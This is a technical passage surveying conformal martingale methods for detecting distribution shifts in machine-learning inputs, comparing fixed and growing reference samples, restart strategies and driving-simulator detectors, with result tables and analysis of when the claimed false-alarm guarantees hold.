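The gambler loses money on the fifth input even though it again lands in the top slot. After four such inputs, the most likely explanation under the null hypothesis is that all four reference scores were unusually low. To keep winning, the gambler has to put more than 5/9 on the top slot. The probability that ten normal inputs in a row land there is 1/1,001. If the ranks were independent, it would be about one in ten million, so the naive bet badly overstates the evidence when the reference sample is small.

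The fixed reference is also closely related to the growing reference. Knowing which small gap an input falls into is the same as knowing its rank among all earlier scores. A gambler with a growing reference who remembers which scores came from the original sample could therefore place exactly the same bets. The two monitors differ in how they bet, and the growing reference holds at least as much information.

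### Bets on order and dispersion

With 1,000 reference scores, the gambler would have to choose 1,001 probabilities before each input. Kuang and Xia reduce this to one number by choosing a function h of the placement, called a feature, before seeing any data. The payoff of an input is the value of h at its placement minus the value expected under the null hypothesis:

Zₜ = h(uₜ) − Σⱼ πⱼ h((j − 1)/n).

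The test then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λZₜ, where the online Newton step sets λ between −1 and 1. The feature must average 0 over [0, 1], and its highest and lowest values can differ by at most 1. These conditions keep the wealth from becoming negative.

The order feature, h(u) = u − ½, responds to shifts that move scores up or down. The dispersion feature, h(u) = |2u − 1| − ½, is positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, so it responds to changes in spread. If the standard deviation of normally distributed scores increases by 50%, the order feature still averages 0, but the dispersion feature's average rises from 0 to 0.13.

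An operator who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can split the starting money equally between the two features. The total wealth is then always at least half of what it would have been with all the money on the better feature.

In the example with four reference scores, the first input in the top slot has an order payoff of 0.5. That input raises the expected value of the feature, so the payoff falls to 0.42 for the second such input and 0.36 for the third. In general, if the shift is present from the start, the average payoff of the tth input is (n + 1)/(n + t) times that of the first. The expected p-value under a growing reference returns to ½ at almost exactly this rate. Shifted inputs therefore still change the odds in this method, even though the fixed reference stops them from changing the ranks.

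### Results on simulated scores and CIFAR-10-C

Kuang and Xia repeated Shaer and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 normally distributed reference scores and 1,000 runs per setting. For five of the nine settings, the table gives the number of shifted inputs each method needed to detect 80% of shifts. In the delayed settings, the counts exclude runs that raised an alarm before the shift.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Order feature | Portfolio | Conditional martingale | Growing reference |
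|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from the start | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| 2, from the start | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| 2, around input 200 | 27 | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| 2, around input 4,000 | 113 | 111 | 147 | 167 |
| Rising by 0.015 per input | 68 | 71 | 77 | 76 |

The order feature was the fastest or nearly the fastest of the four methods in every row, and it beat the conditional martingale by 10% to 23% in all nine settings. Part of its lead over the growing reference comes from its larger bets. In the algorithms that Kuang and Xia list, a single input can multiply the wealth by at most 1.25 with the growing reference, about 1.43 with the conditional martingale and 1.5 with the order feature. Reaching a wealth of 20 therefore takes at least 14 inputs with the growing reference and at least eight with the order feature. For large shifts, this limit alone could account for most of the difference between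 the two.

They also tested three shifts that leave the scores symmetric around the same centre: a 50% increase in the standard deviation and two changes of shape. After 1,000 inputs, the dispersion feature and the portfolio had detected almost all of them. The order feature, the conditional martingale and the growing reference had detected almost none, because all three used linear bets. The comparison did not include a growing reference with bets on spread, such as the polynomial bets in the wine experiments, so it shows that the dispersion feature helps but not whether the fixed reference does.

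On unchanged normal data, no method raised a false alarm in more than 5% of 10,000 runs of 20,000 inputs each, at any reference sample size from 10 to 5,000.

The differences were much larger with small reference samples. For this test, Kuang and Xia used CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images. The score was again the entropy of a classifier's probabilities, and the stream contained 5,000 corrupted images at the highest severity. The table gives the number of images needed to detect 80% of shifts over 150 trials at each reference size.

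| Method | 20 reference images | 30 reference images | 50 reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order feature | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Portfolio | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Growing reference | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Conditional martingale | Not reached in 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The growing reference beat the conditional martingale at all three sizes. In this test δ was 0.05, so the correction for the finite reference sample was about 0.30 with 20 images and 0.19 with 50. The conditional martingale was therefore guaranteed to detect a shift only if the entropy score's AUROC was above about 0.80 with 20 images or 0.69 with 50. All three samples are far smaller than the 500 images that Shaer and colleagues recommend, so the result does not contradict theirs. But an operator with only a few dozen normal examples should avoid the conditional martingale.

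### Two meanings of a 5% false-alarm rate

The two fixed-reference methods bound the false-alarm probability in different ways. For the predictive rank martingale, the probability is at most α on average over all possible reference samples, a property called marginal validity. For the conditional martingale, it is at most α given the operator's particular reference sample, but this bound can fail for a fraction δ of samples.

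If 1,000 operators each collect their own reference sample and set α = 0.05, marginal validity limits the expected number of false alarms among them to 50. It still allows 50 operators to have samples that make a false alarm certain while the other 950 never get one. With the conditional guarantee and δ = 0.1, about 900 or more operators have a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, but there is no limit for the rest. Bates and colleagues argue that an average over other people's samples may do little to reassure someone who has paid for a single expensive dataset. The difference also matters to a company that uses one reference sample for a whole fleet, since an unlucky sample would affect every vehicle.

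Kuang and Xia point out that the conditional guarantee does not limit the overall false-alarm probability to α. If the excluded samples always led to a false alarm, the total would be

α + (1 − α)δ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145.

The conditional martingale can exceed its nominal false-alarm level with continuous scores, but the example constructed to show this is extreme. With five reference scores, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the false-alarm probability is at least 1.2%.

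Tied scores are a more practical danger. In another test, every score was 0 or 1 with equal probability, both in the reference sample of 1,000 and in the stream. The conditional martingale raised a false alarm within 200 inputs in all 5,000 runs, while the order feature did so in 3.4% of them. The proof assumes that F(X) is uniform, which ties make false. Here a score of 1 has a placement of 1 and a score of 0 has a placement of about ½, so the average placement is about 0.75 even without a change, instead of the 0.5 expected under a uniform distribution. An operator whose score takes only a few values should break ties at random before using the method.

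For continuous scores, an operator can bring the overall probability down to 5% by splitting that 5% between δ and the wealth test, setting δ = 0.025 and raising the wealth threshold from 20 to 39. With 1,000 reference scores, this choice of δ widens the band only from 0.039 to 0.047.

### What a finite reference sample can prove

Kuang and Xia prove that a stronger guarantee, one that holds for every reference sample, would make the monitor useless. If its false-alarm probability is at most α for every distribution and every reference sample, then its probability of detecting any shift is also at most α. With α = 5%, it would do no better than a monitor that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time.

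Suppose the reference sample contains 1,000 clear-weather images and the stream shows only heavy rain. The proof considers the possibility that the distribution of normal inputs is almost entirely rain, with a tiny share of probability on those exact 1,000 images, and that the reference sample was a very unlikely draw. In that case nothing has changed, so the monitor must raise an alarm with probability at most α. As the share of clear images shrinks towards zero, this stream becomes indistinguishable from one of pure rain. The same limit must therefore apply to pure rain, even if the reference sample was ordinary and the weather really has changed.

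Marginal validity avoids this result because it gives very unusual samples little weight, but it still limits detection when the reference sample is small. An endless stream of shifted inputs can reveal the new distribution Q completely, but it adds no information about the old distribution P. The monitor still has to decide whether the n reference scores could also have come from Q, so its detection probability cannot exceed that of the best level-α test for telling n draws from P apart from n draws from Q.

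For normally distributed scores whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, this maximum is

Φ(√n × |μ| − z),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The table gives the highest possible probability of ever detecting a shift that is present from the first input.

| Shift in the mean | 20 reference scores | 50 reference scores | 100 reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
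| 0.25 standard deviations | 30% | 55% | 80% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 72% | 97% | 99.96% |
| 1 standard deviation | 99.8% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

With 20 reference scores, every distribution-free monitor with α = 0.05, including one with a growing reference, therefore misses at least 28% of half-standard-deviation shifts, however long it runs. Normal inputs that arrive before the shift provide more information about P. If m of them arrive, the same argument applies with n + m in place of n, so the cap matters mainly for shifts at or soon after the start of deployment.

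Shaer and colleagues' theorem that detection is eventually certain is consistent with these limits, because it concerns a given reference sample and requires the average placement of shifted inputs to differ from ½ by more than the band width. If the stream in fact has the same distribution as the reference data, a sample can meet this condition only if the DKW bound failed for it, which puts it in the fraction δ that the guarantee excludes. An alarm can therefore be certain only because the conditional martingale's guarantee has exceptions. With no exceptions, δ would be 0, the band would be infinitely wide and the gambler could never profit.

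The cap on detection, by contrast, is an average over reference samples. Some samples from the old distribution happen to look like samples from the new one, and the theorem's condition fails for those. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the AUROC is about 0.64, well below the 0.77 that the conditional martingale needs with 20 reference scores and δ = 0.1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a typical sample of that size. For a shift of two standard deviations, the AUROC is 0.92, so nearly every sample meets the condition, and the cap is also close to 100%.

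## Detecting a shift that starts late

Normal inputs that arrive before a shift can delay the alarm by hundreds of inputs, even though they show what normal looks like and so make the shift easier to recognise in principle. The delay occurs because a gambler who keeps betting on normal inputs slowly loses money, while one who learns from them may stop betting.

### What a long normal period costs

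Take the linear bet f(p) = 1 + η(½ − p) with η = 0.5. On normal inputs its expected log factor is

∫₀¹ log(1 + 0.5 × (½ − p)) dp ≈ −0.0106.

After 4,000 normal inputs, the log-wealth is typically about −42, and it must reach log 20 ≈ 3 to raise an alarm at α = 0.05. Suppose the mean score then rises by one standard deviation, and the reference sample is so large that contamination does not matter. The log-wealth now grows by about 0.116 per input, so the alarm takes about 390 inputs, compared with 26 without the normal period.

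A smaller bet loses less on the normal inputs before the shift. After T normal inputs and r shifted ones, a small bet η gives a log-wealth of roughly ηδr − η²T/24, where δ is the gap between ½ and the average p-value after the shift. The best bet size, η = 12δr/T, gives a log-wealth of 6δ²r²/T. In the example δ is 0.26, so the log-wealth reaches 3 after about 170 shifted inputs, and this delay grows with √T instead of T. A mixture of many bet sizes can come close to this delay even when T is unknown. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that for sufficiently rich mixtures the delay grows at most slightly faster than √(T log T).

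Bets that adapt have a different problem, which is that they respond slowly after a late shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona) found that martingales using the online Newton step had lost little by the time of the shift, with a median log-wealth between −1 and 0, but η then took a long time to move away from zero. Each adjustment to η is divided by a sum that grows by about 1/12 per normal input, so after 4,000 normal inputs a small p-value moves η only about a nineteenth as far as it would after 200.

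### Examples with a delay proportional to T

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct cases in which a standard conformal martingale has a detection delay much longer than √T. In one, the scores are uniform on [0, 1] before the shift and have a density proportional to eˣ afterwards. The gambler always bets with that density, which would be the best bet if the reference sample were infinitely large. Each normal input reduces log-wealth by 0.041 on average, and a shifted input can increase it by at most 0.459, so the delay is at least about 9% of T.

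With a growing reference, the outcome is worse than this bound suggests. The expected gain from the k-th shifted input is about 0.082 × T/(T + k) − 0.041, which turns negative once there are about as many shifted inputs as normal ones. The gains before then total 0.016T, less than half of the 0.041T lost before the shift. If T is large, the monitor will typically never raise the alarm.

The paper's next example shows that hedging between a few bets is not enough. The gambler splits the money between two accounts, one making the right bet and the other making a bet half as strong in the wrong direction. Over 1,000 normal inputs, log-wealth falls by about 41 in the first account and only about 10 in the second, so almost all the remaining money is in the wrong account when the shift arrives.

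### Resetting the wealth

According to Volkhonskiy and colleagues, Ho made the first attempt to detect changes with conformal martingales in 2005, but considered only two martingale tests. Their own paper, from 2017, tackles the loss of wealth directly. Instead of the log-wealth, they track

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + log fₙ(pₙ)), starting from C₀ = 0.

Whenever the log-wealth would fall below zero, the gambler gets enough new money to restart with a wealth of 1. The log-wealth therefore never has to rise by more than the threshold's value to reach it, however late the shift comes. The log-wealth with these restarts, Cₙ, equals the current log-wealth without them minus its lowest value so far. This is the conformal version of CUSUM, the cumulative-sum procedure that Page introduced in 1954.

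The new money breaks the supermartingale property, so Ville's inequality no longer applies to Cₙ. Volkhonskiy and colleagues acknowledge this and use simulations to compare methods at equal false-alarm rates. The table gives the mean detection delay when 5% of runs raise a false alarm before the shift, which starts at input 100. The conformal methods score each input by its distance to the nearest training examples.

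| Method | Mean rises by 1 standard deviation | By 1.5 | By 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, factor 1.5 for p below ½ and 0.5 otherwise | 33.5 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| Conformal, density learned beforehand from an example shift | 34.4 | 11.1 | 6.2 |
| Conformal, density of the last 100 p-values | 65.3 | 22.0 | 11.6 |
| Conformal, average of all power bets | 193.3 | 71.0 | 16.6 |
| Classical CUSUM, both means unknown | 61.6 | 19.5 | 10.1 |
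| Classical CUSUM, both distributions known | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The two best conformal versions were three to six times slower than a CUSUM given both distributions, but faster than one given only that they are normal. The average of power bets probably did badly because resetting makes a single large factor more likely to cause a false alarm. One p-value of 0.001 multiplies the wealth by 21, and about 10% of runs with 100 inputs and no shift contain a p-value that small, so the threshold has to be much higher than 21 to hold false alarms at 5%.

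### A new gambler for every input

A conformal CUSUM can still guarantee a minimum average run length. The proof goes through a related procedure, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. If Wₙ is the wealth of an ordinary conformal martingale, the two statistics are

CUSUM: the largest of Wₙ/W₀, Wₙ/W₁, …, Wₙ/Wₙ₋₁;
Shiryaev–Roberts: the sum of the same ratios.

Suppose a martingale's wealth goes 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 1. The ordinary martingale ends at its starting value of 1. The ratios of the final wealth to each earlier value are 1, 2, 5 and 2.5. The CUSUM statistic is the largest of these, 5, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is their sum, 10.5.

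To see where the guarantee comes from, imagine that a new gambler joins before every input, brings one unit of money and copies the existing bets. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R is their combined wealth:

Rₙ = (Rₙ₋₁ + 1) × fₙ(pₙ).

Under the null hypothesis the bets are fair, so the expected total equals the money brought in, one unit per input. If the alarm sounds when R reaches γ, the expected number of inputs up to that point is at least γ. CUSUM uses only the most successful gambler's money, so with the same threshold it never raises the alarm earlier. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas credit both results to Vovk.

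However, the newcomers copy bets that already reflect the whole normal period. In the example with two accounts, a gambler who joins after 1,000 normal inputs puts nearly everything on the wrong bet. An e-detector can avoid this by starting a fresh strategy at every input, with the money split evenly again. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use the definition from Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, in which an e-detector is a nonnegative process whose expected value under the null hypothesis, at any stopping time, is at most the expected stopping time. They also prove that, for their own e-detectors, the chance of a false alarm within the first m inputs is at most m/γ. With γ = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 inputs is at most 1%. The bound therefore rules out frequent early alarms, which a high average time to a false alarm does not do by itself.

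They argue that the older CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures can have delays of order √γ. Their example with a single bet is not a fair test of those procedures, because it combines a linear bet with a shift that leaves the average p-value at ½. Such a bet cannot profit from the shift, even with fresh starts. Their example with two accounts is more convincing. In both examples, the delay is of order √γ because they place the shift at input √γ and show that the delay is proportional to the shift's position.

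### Dividing one unit of money among all start times

Limiting the false-alarm probability instead requires the gamblers to share a single unit of money. The gambler who starts at input k receives a share wₖ and holds it in cash until that input. If the shares sum to 1, the total wealth is a test martingale, and Ville's inequality applies again. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas cover both cases with one theorem, in which the sum of the shares controls the false-alarm probability and the largest share controls the average run length.

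A gambler who starts right after the shift has lost nothing, but begins with only wₖ. The cost in log-wealth is log(1/wₖ), so the shares should shrink as slowly as possible. Halving the share at every input would make the cost proportional to T again. Shares proportional to 1/k² cost about 2 log T. Liu and colleagues choose

wₖ = log 2 × (1/log(k + 1) − 1/log(k + 2)),

which costs about log T + 2 log log T. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use nearly the same shares. The table compares the cost with the typical loss of the constant linear bet.

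| Normal inputs before the shift | Log-wealth lost by the constant bet | Most that restarting can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| 4,000 | 42 | 12.9 |
| 40,000 | 424 | 15.7 |

The last column is an upper limit, because gamblers who started shortly before the shift have lost little and add to the total. Restarting can still hurt more than it helps when the shift comes after a few hundred inputs.

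### The shortest possible delay

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence a shifted input provides on average. If P and Q are the distributions before and after the shift, with densities p and q, it is

D(Q‖P) = E[log(q(X)/p(X))], where X comes from Q.

This is the fastest rate at which log-wealth can grow for a gambler who knows both distributions. For normally distributed scores whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, this rate is μ²/2.

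Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that when a shift starts late, after T normal inputs, their restarted method detects it with a delay of about log T / D(Q‖P). They also prove that no method with a bounded false-alarm probability can do better to first order. For a shift of one standard deviation, log T / D(Q‖P) is about 17 inputs when T is 4,000 and 30 when T is four million. Their version with a guaranteed average run length of γ has a delay of about log γ / D(Q‖P), which does not depend on T.

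Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order with a smaller constant, and their proof shows where log T comes from.

1. Divide the inputs from t to 2t into windows of d inputs each. There are about t/d windows.
2. On an unchanged stream, the chances of an alarm in each window add up to at most α. At least one window therefore has a chance of at most αd/t.
3. Suppose the shift starts at the beginning of that window. To detect it promptly, the monitor must now be likely to raise an alarm there, although this was almost impossible before.
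4. Only the d inputs in the window have changed, and together they supply d × D(Q‖P) of log-evidence on average. This has to be roughly log(t/(αd)), so d must grow with log t.

With t = 4,000, d = 20 and α = 0.05, there are 200 windows, and at least one of them has at most a 1 in 4,000 chance of a false alarm. The argument also applies to monitors that are given P and Q. A guarantee on the average run length avoids the logarithm because it allows false alarms at a steady rate indefinitely.

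To reach the optimal delay without knowing Q, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas learn a better score from the ranks. They divide the stream into short blocks and make a histogram of the ranks in the previous block. After a shift, the tall bins show where shifted inputs tend to land. Before each new input, they reorder the possible ranks so that those in tall bins count as the highest, and then bet on high ranks. The p-values stay uniform and independent because the reordering depends only on earlier ranks, as any valid bet must.

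The theorem has little bearing on streams of realistic length. The paper's formula limits the number of bins to at most the eighth root of log t, rounded down to a power of two. A second bin cannot appear until log t reaches 256, after about 10¹¹¹ inputs. Until then the histogram is flat and the rearrangement changes nothing, so in practice the method is a set of restarts with a fixed score.

### Simulated delays with a growing reference

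Bhattacharyya and Ramdas directly test restarts with a fixed score in simulations. The scores are normally distributed, and their mean rises by 1.2 standard deviations after T inputs. Both methods use the power bet f(p) = 0.15p^(−0.85) with α = 0.05. There are 50 simulated streams for each T, and each stream continues for 5T inputs after the shift. For the medians in the table, a missed shift counts as a delay of 5T.

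| Normal inputs (T) | Shifts detected, standard martingale | Shifts detected, with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | 1,250 (the maximum) |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

This power bet exaggerates the advantage of restarting. It loses about 1.05 of log-wealth per normal input, a hundred times as much as the linear bet with η = 0.5, and gains only about 0.28 per shifted input even without contamination, so the standard martingale had almost no chance of recovering. A gentler bet or a mixture would have been a stronger baseline.

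In the column for restarts, most detected shifts took a few dozen inputs to detect, but with 250 normal inputs the method missed 72% of shifts. Restarting preserves the gambler's money, but shifted inputs still contaminate the growing reference, so if the method doesn't raise an alarm quickly, it may never raise one.

### Why the theory needs late shifts

These optimality results hold as T grows without limit. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that when the time of the shift is fixed, no monitor with a bounded false-alarm probability is guaranteed to detect every shift, however long it runs.

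If a monitor's false-alarm probability must be at most α on every unchanged stream, it cannot be certain to detect a change from P to Q after ten normal inputs when Q produces only inputs that P could also have produced. To be certain, it would have to raise an alarm for practically every set of ten inputs from P followed by an endless stream from Q. Ten inputs from Q are also possible under P, so the monitor would also be certain to raise an alarm on a stream that comes from Q throughout. That stream has not changed, so the probability of an alarm on it may be at most α.

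A finite reference sample imposes this same limit. With ten normal inputs, no other reference data and α = 0.05, no distribution-free monitor can detect more than about 47% of half-standard-deviation shifts in normally distributed scores. An operator who expects early shifts therefore needs more reference data, because a better betting strategy cannot make up for the shortage.

### Bets as a portfolio of three assets

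Liu and colleagues combine restarts with the conditional martingale, which compares every input with a fixed reference sample and lowers the return on each bet to allow for the sample's error. They treat a bet as an investment in three assets. Cash keeps its value, the up asset gains when scores rise, and the down asset gains when they fall. With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 0.1, an input that scores above 90% of the reference multiplies the up asset by 1.67 and the down asset by 0.19. Holding half the money in cash and half in the up asset multiplies the total by 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.67 = 1.34, the same factor as a bet of η = ½.

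This lets them replace the online Newton step with the universal portfolio, which Thomas Cover introduced in 1991. It spreads the money over every division between the three assets and lets each portion grow separately. After m inputs, its wealth is at least 1/(2m + 1) times that of the best fixed division in hindsight. It has no learning rate, warm-up period or limit on bet size to set. Holding both the up and the down asset would incur tax on each, so the test bets only the difference between them, which never gives less wealth.

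A new universal portfolio starts at every input, with the share wₖ of the initial money given above. The first receives 37%. After 4,000 inputs, about 8% is still held in cash for later portfolios, so the wealth cannot fall below about 0.08 during those inputs.

The simulation used normally distributed scores, with 1,000 reference scores and a shift of one standard deviation. The table gives median delays over 100 runs per setting. The conditional martingale and the growing reference both use the online Newton step.

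| Normal inputs before the shift | Restarted portfolio | Conditional martingale | Growing reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| 200 | 43 | 44 | 50 |
| 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |

The portfolio's delay hardly changes between 600 and 4,000 normal inputs, while the other two delays nearly triple. A gambler who knew the time of the shift and the best constant bet would need about 11 inputs. Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the portfolio's expected delay that grows with log T, but its constants are so large that, for 4,000 normal inputs and a typical reference sample, the limit is more than 15,000 shifted inputs. The limit is useful for describing how the delay grows, but the simulations are a better guide to actual delays.

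### Results on ImageNet-C

Liu and colleagues extended the ImageNet-C experiment of Shaer and colleagues by placing up to 8,000 clean images before the corrupted ones. They followed every stream for 2,000 corrupted images. The table gives the median number of corrupted images before the alarm.

| Reference images | Clean images before the shift | Restarted portfolio | Conditional martingale | Growing reference |
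|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 83 | 93 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90.5 | 130.5 | 80.5 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 114.5 | 388 | 250.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 | 84.5 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 50.5 | 244.5 | 264 |

When no clean images precede the shift, most of the portfolio's lead comes from the other methods' 50-image warm-up. After 8,000 clean images, the warm-up no longer matters, and with 1,000 reference images the portfolio detects the shift about five times as fast as either alternative.

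With only 100 reference images, the portfolio has a weakness that the overall medians do not show. It missed 8% of the shifts that began after 8,000 clean images, while the growing reference missed none. For the "digital" corruptions, the portfolio's median delay was 1,064.5 images, compared with 383.5 for the growing reference. The portfolio's fixed reference makes no use of the 8,000 clean images, so its small size continues to limit detection. Restarts with a growing reference might do better, but the experiment did not include them.

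### Running time

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts need one multiplication per input if the bet is fixed. The restarted universal portfolio needs much more computation because it tracks a polynomial whose number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs. Computing it directly for T inputs takes time proportional to T³. Liu and colleagues reduce this to T² log T by processing blocks of inputs together with fast Fourier methods. For 12,000 inputs, their algorithm took 43 seconds instead of 242 on one processor core, but used 7.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.8. A computer with 32 gigabytes of memory can handle about 20,000 inputs in a single run, or five and a half hours of monitoring at one input per second.

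Most of this computation comes from covering every possible portfolio rather than from restarting. With a fixed bet, all the gamblers who have started can share one account. Before each input, the monitor adds the next share wₖ to the account and then multiplies the balance by the bet's factor. An operator could keep, for example, 21 such accounts with bets from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and divide each share equally among them. Each input would then take 21 additions and 21 multiplications. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, although the delay bound for the full portfolio would no longer apply.

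## Martingale detectors for cameras and other correlated inputs

The guarantees described so far require normal inputs to be exchangeable with the reference sample, but consecutive video frames are not. Suppose a road sign gives a frame a score that only 5% of normal frames exceed. With the power bet at ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by √5, or about 2.24. If the sign stays in view for one second at 20 frames per second, the wealth grows by a factor of 5¹⁰, almost ten million, although the 20 frames contain little more evidence than one.

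Such an alarm is technically correct, since the stream isn't exchangeable. *Conformal testing* even designs martingales to grow on sequences in which each value depends on the one before. But an alarm that only reflects the similarity of neighbouring frames doesn't help an operator who wants to know about heavy rain or a broken sensor.

### Two detectors for driving systems

Cai and Koutsoukos introduced martingales to OOD detection in driving systems in 2020. Their two detectors rank scores against a fixed reference sample and combine N p-values with the simple mixture, which averages over all power bets. The detectors differ in where the p-values come from.

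The first uses a variational autoencoder. This network turns an image into a probability distribution over short codes and can rebuild an image from any code drawn from that distribution. For each frame, the detector works as follows.

1. Draw N codes and rebuild an image from each.
2. Score each rebuilt image by its squared difference from the original frame.
3. Turn each score into a p-value, the share of reference scores at least as high.
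4. Combine the N p-values into a mixture value Mₜ.
5. Feed the logarithm of Mₜ to CUSUM, with S₀ = 0:

   Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ).

6. Raise the alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ.

The constant δ stops the total from creeping upwards on normal frames.

The second detector uses deep support vector data description. Its network maps each image to a point, and training pulls the points of normal images towards a fixed centre. The score is the squared distance from that centre. Since this gives only one score per frame, the detector combines the p-values of the last N frames. It raises an alarm when log Mₜ exceeds τ, without using CUSUM.

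### Rain, painted lines and running times

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the braking test, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. The training set contained 8,160 images with rain between 0 and 20 on the simulator's 100-point scale, and the reference sample contained 2,040 more. The rain stayed below 20 in 108 test episodes and gradually rose above 20 in the other 92. The delay is the average number of frames between the rain passing 20 and the alarm, at 20 frames per second.

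| Detector | N | Settings | False alarms in 108 normal episodes | Delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | δ = 5, τ = 42 | 2 | 17.9 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | δ = 5, τ = 49 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | δ = 6, τ = 156 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | δ = 10, τ = 106 | 0 | 19.3 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | δ = 16, τ = 250 | 2 | 17.6 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | δ = 18, τ = 240 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Distance to centre | 5 | τ = 8 | 2 | 15.1 |
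| Distance to centre | 5 | τ = 9 | 1 | 20.9 |
| Distance to centre | 10 | τ = 12 | 1 | 14.4 |
| Distance to centre | 10 | τ = 14 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Distance to centre | 20 | τ = 16 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Distance to centre | 20 | τ = 17 | 0 | 13.3 |

Neither detector missed a rainy episode at any setting. A delay of 18 frames is 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 25 metres.

The false-alarm counts are weaker evidence than they look. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 frames, and they describe no separate episodes for testing the chosen values. The 108 normal runs also last only about seven seconds each, or roughly 13 minutes in total. Even without any tuning, zero false alarms in 13 minutes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per hour, at 95% confidence.

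The second test used a network that steers directly from camera images. Other researchers had designed patterns of black lines that make the car leave its path at a right-hand corner when painted on the road. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes with painted lines, 69 of which ended in a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos give no false-alarm count for this test, and the reference sample contained only 127 images.

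The autoencoder needed about 19 milliseconds per frame with N = 5, 37 with N = 10 and 75 with N = 20. The braking system receives a frame every 50 milliseconds, so N = 20 is too slow for it, although the paper describes all the times as being well within the limit. Using N = 5 or 10 instead sacrifices little, since the detection delays were similar. The distance detector took about 2.2 milliseconds at every window length.

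These results come from small networks in one simulator and are now mainly of historical interest. The claim that the method provides a guarantee matters more, because later papers repeated it.

### Testing the claim of a guarantee

The N p-values from a normal frame are not independent and uniform, although the 2020 paper states that they are, because the detector compares all N rebuilt images with the same frame. If a normal frame has a lot of fine detail, all N errors tend to be high together.

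In the extreme case, all N errors are equal. Ten p-values of 0.05 then give a mixture value of about 2,100. A valid martingale would reach that value with a probability of at most one in 2,100, but here 5% of normal frames would reach it. The tuned constants hide much of this problem. The logarithm of 2,100 is about 7.7, so with δ = 6 each such frame adds only 1.7 to the CUSUM total, and it would take more than 90 such frames in a row to reach τ = 156.

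Cai and Koutsoukos withdrew the claim in the journal version of the work, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (2022). They explain that the rebuilt images come from a distribution that depends on the current frame, not from the distribution that produced the reference sample. They now describe their methods for combining several p-values as heuristic.

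Two follow-up papers had meanwhile repeated the original claim: Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020), *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, and Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*.

Two further sources of dependence affect both detectors: every frame is compared with the same reference sample, and consecutive frames resemble each other. The reported false alarms show that the combined effect is large. If each Mₜ were a fair bet given the past, a CUSUM with τ = 250 would run for an average of at least e²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸, frames before a false alarm. But at that setting, two of the 108 normal episodes produced a false alarm, even though each episode lasted only about 140 frames.

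The distance detector fails the same check. Its threshold of 16 for N = 20 corresponds to a wealth of 8.9 million. The normal episodes contain about 15,000 windows, so with valid bets the expected number of false alarms would be at most 0.002, but the detector raised one.

The p-value formula is also flawed because it leaves the new input out of the count. A frame that scores above the whole reference sample gets a p-value of 0, where the power betting function is infinite. With 2,040 reference images, this should happen for one normal frame in 2,041, or about once every 100 seconds. Working code therefore has to set a minimum p-value above 0.

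Ville's bound therefore does not apply to the mixture value. The value may still be a useful score, but the operator has to set its threshold from data.

One valid way to set the threshold is to treat whole episodes as the reference sample. The operator records the highest score in each of n normal episodes and uses the largest of these as the threshold. If the episodes are exchangeable, the score in the next normal episode exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1/(n + 1), however strongly the frames within an episode are correlated. With 108 episodes set aside, this limit is 0.9%. The limit applies to each episode separately, so false alarms still accumulate over a vehicle's lifetime.

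*Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots controlled by vision-language-action models, also counts errors by episode. It defines the false-positive rate as the share of successful runs in which the score ever crosses the threshold, and reports this rate alongside the average time to an alarm in failed runs.

### The argument for short windows

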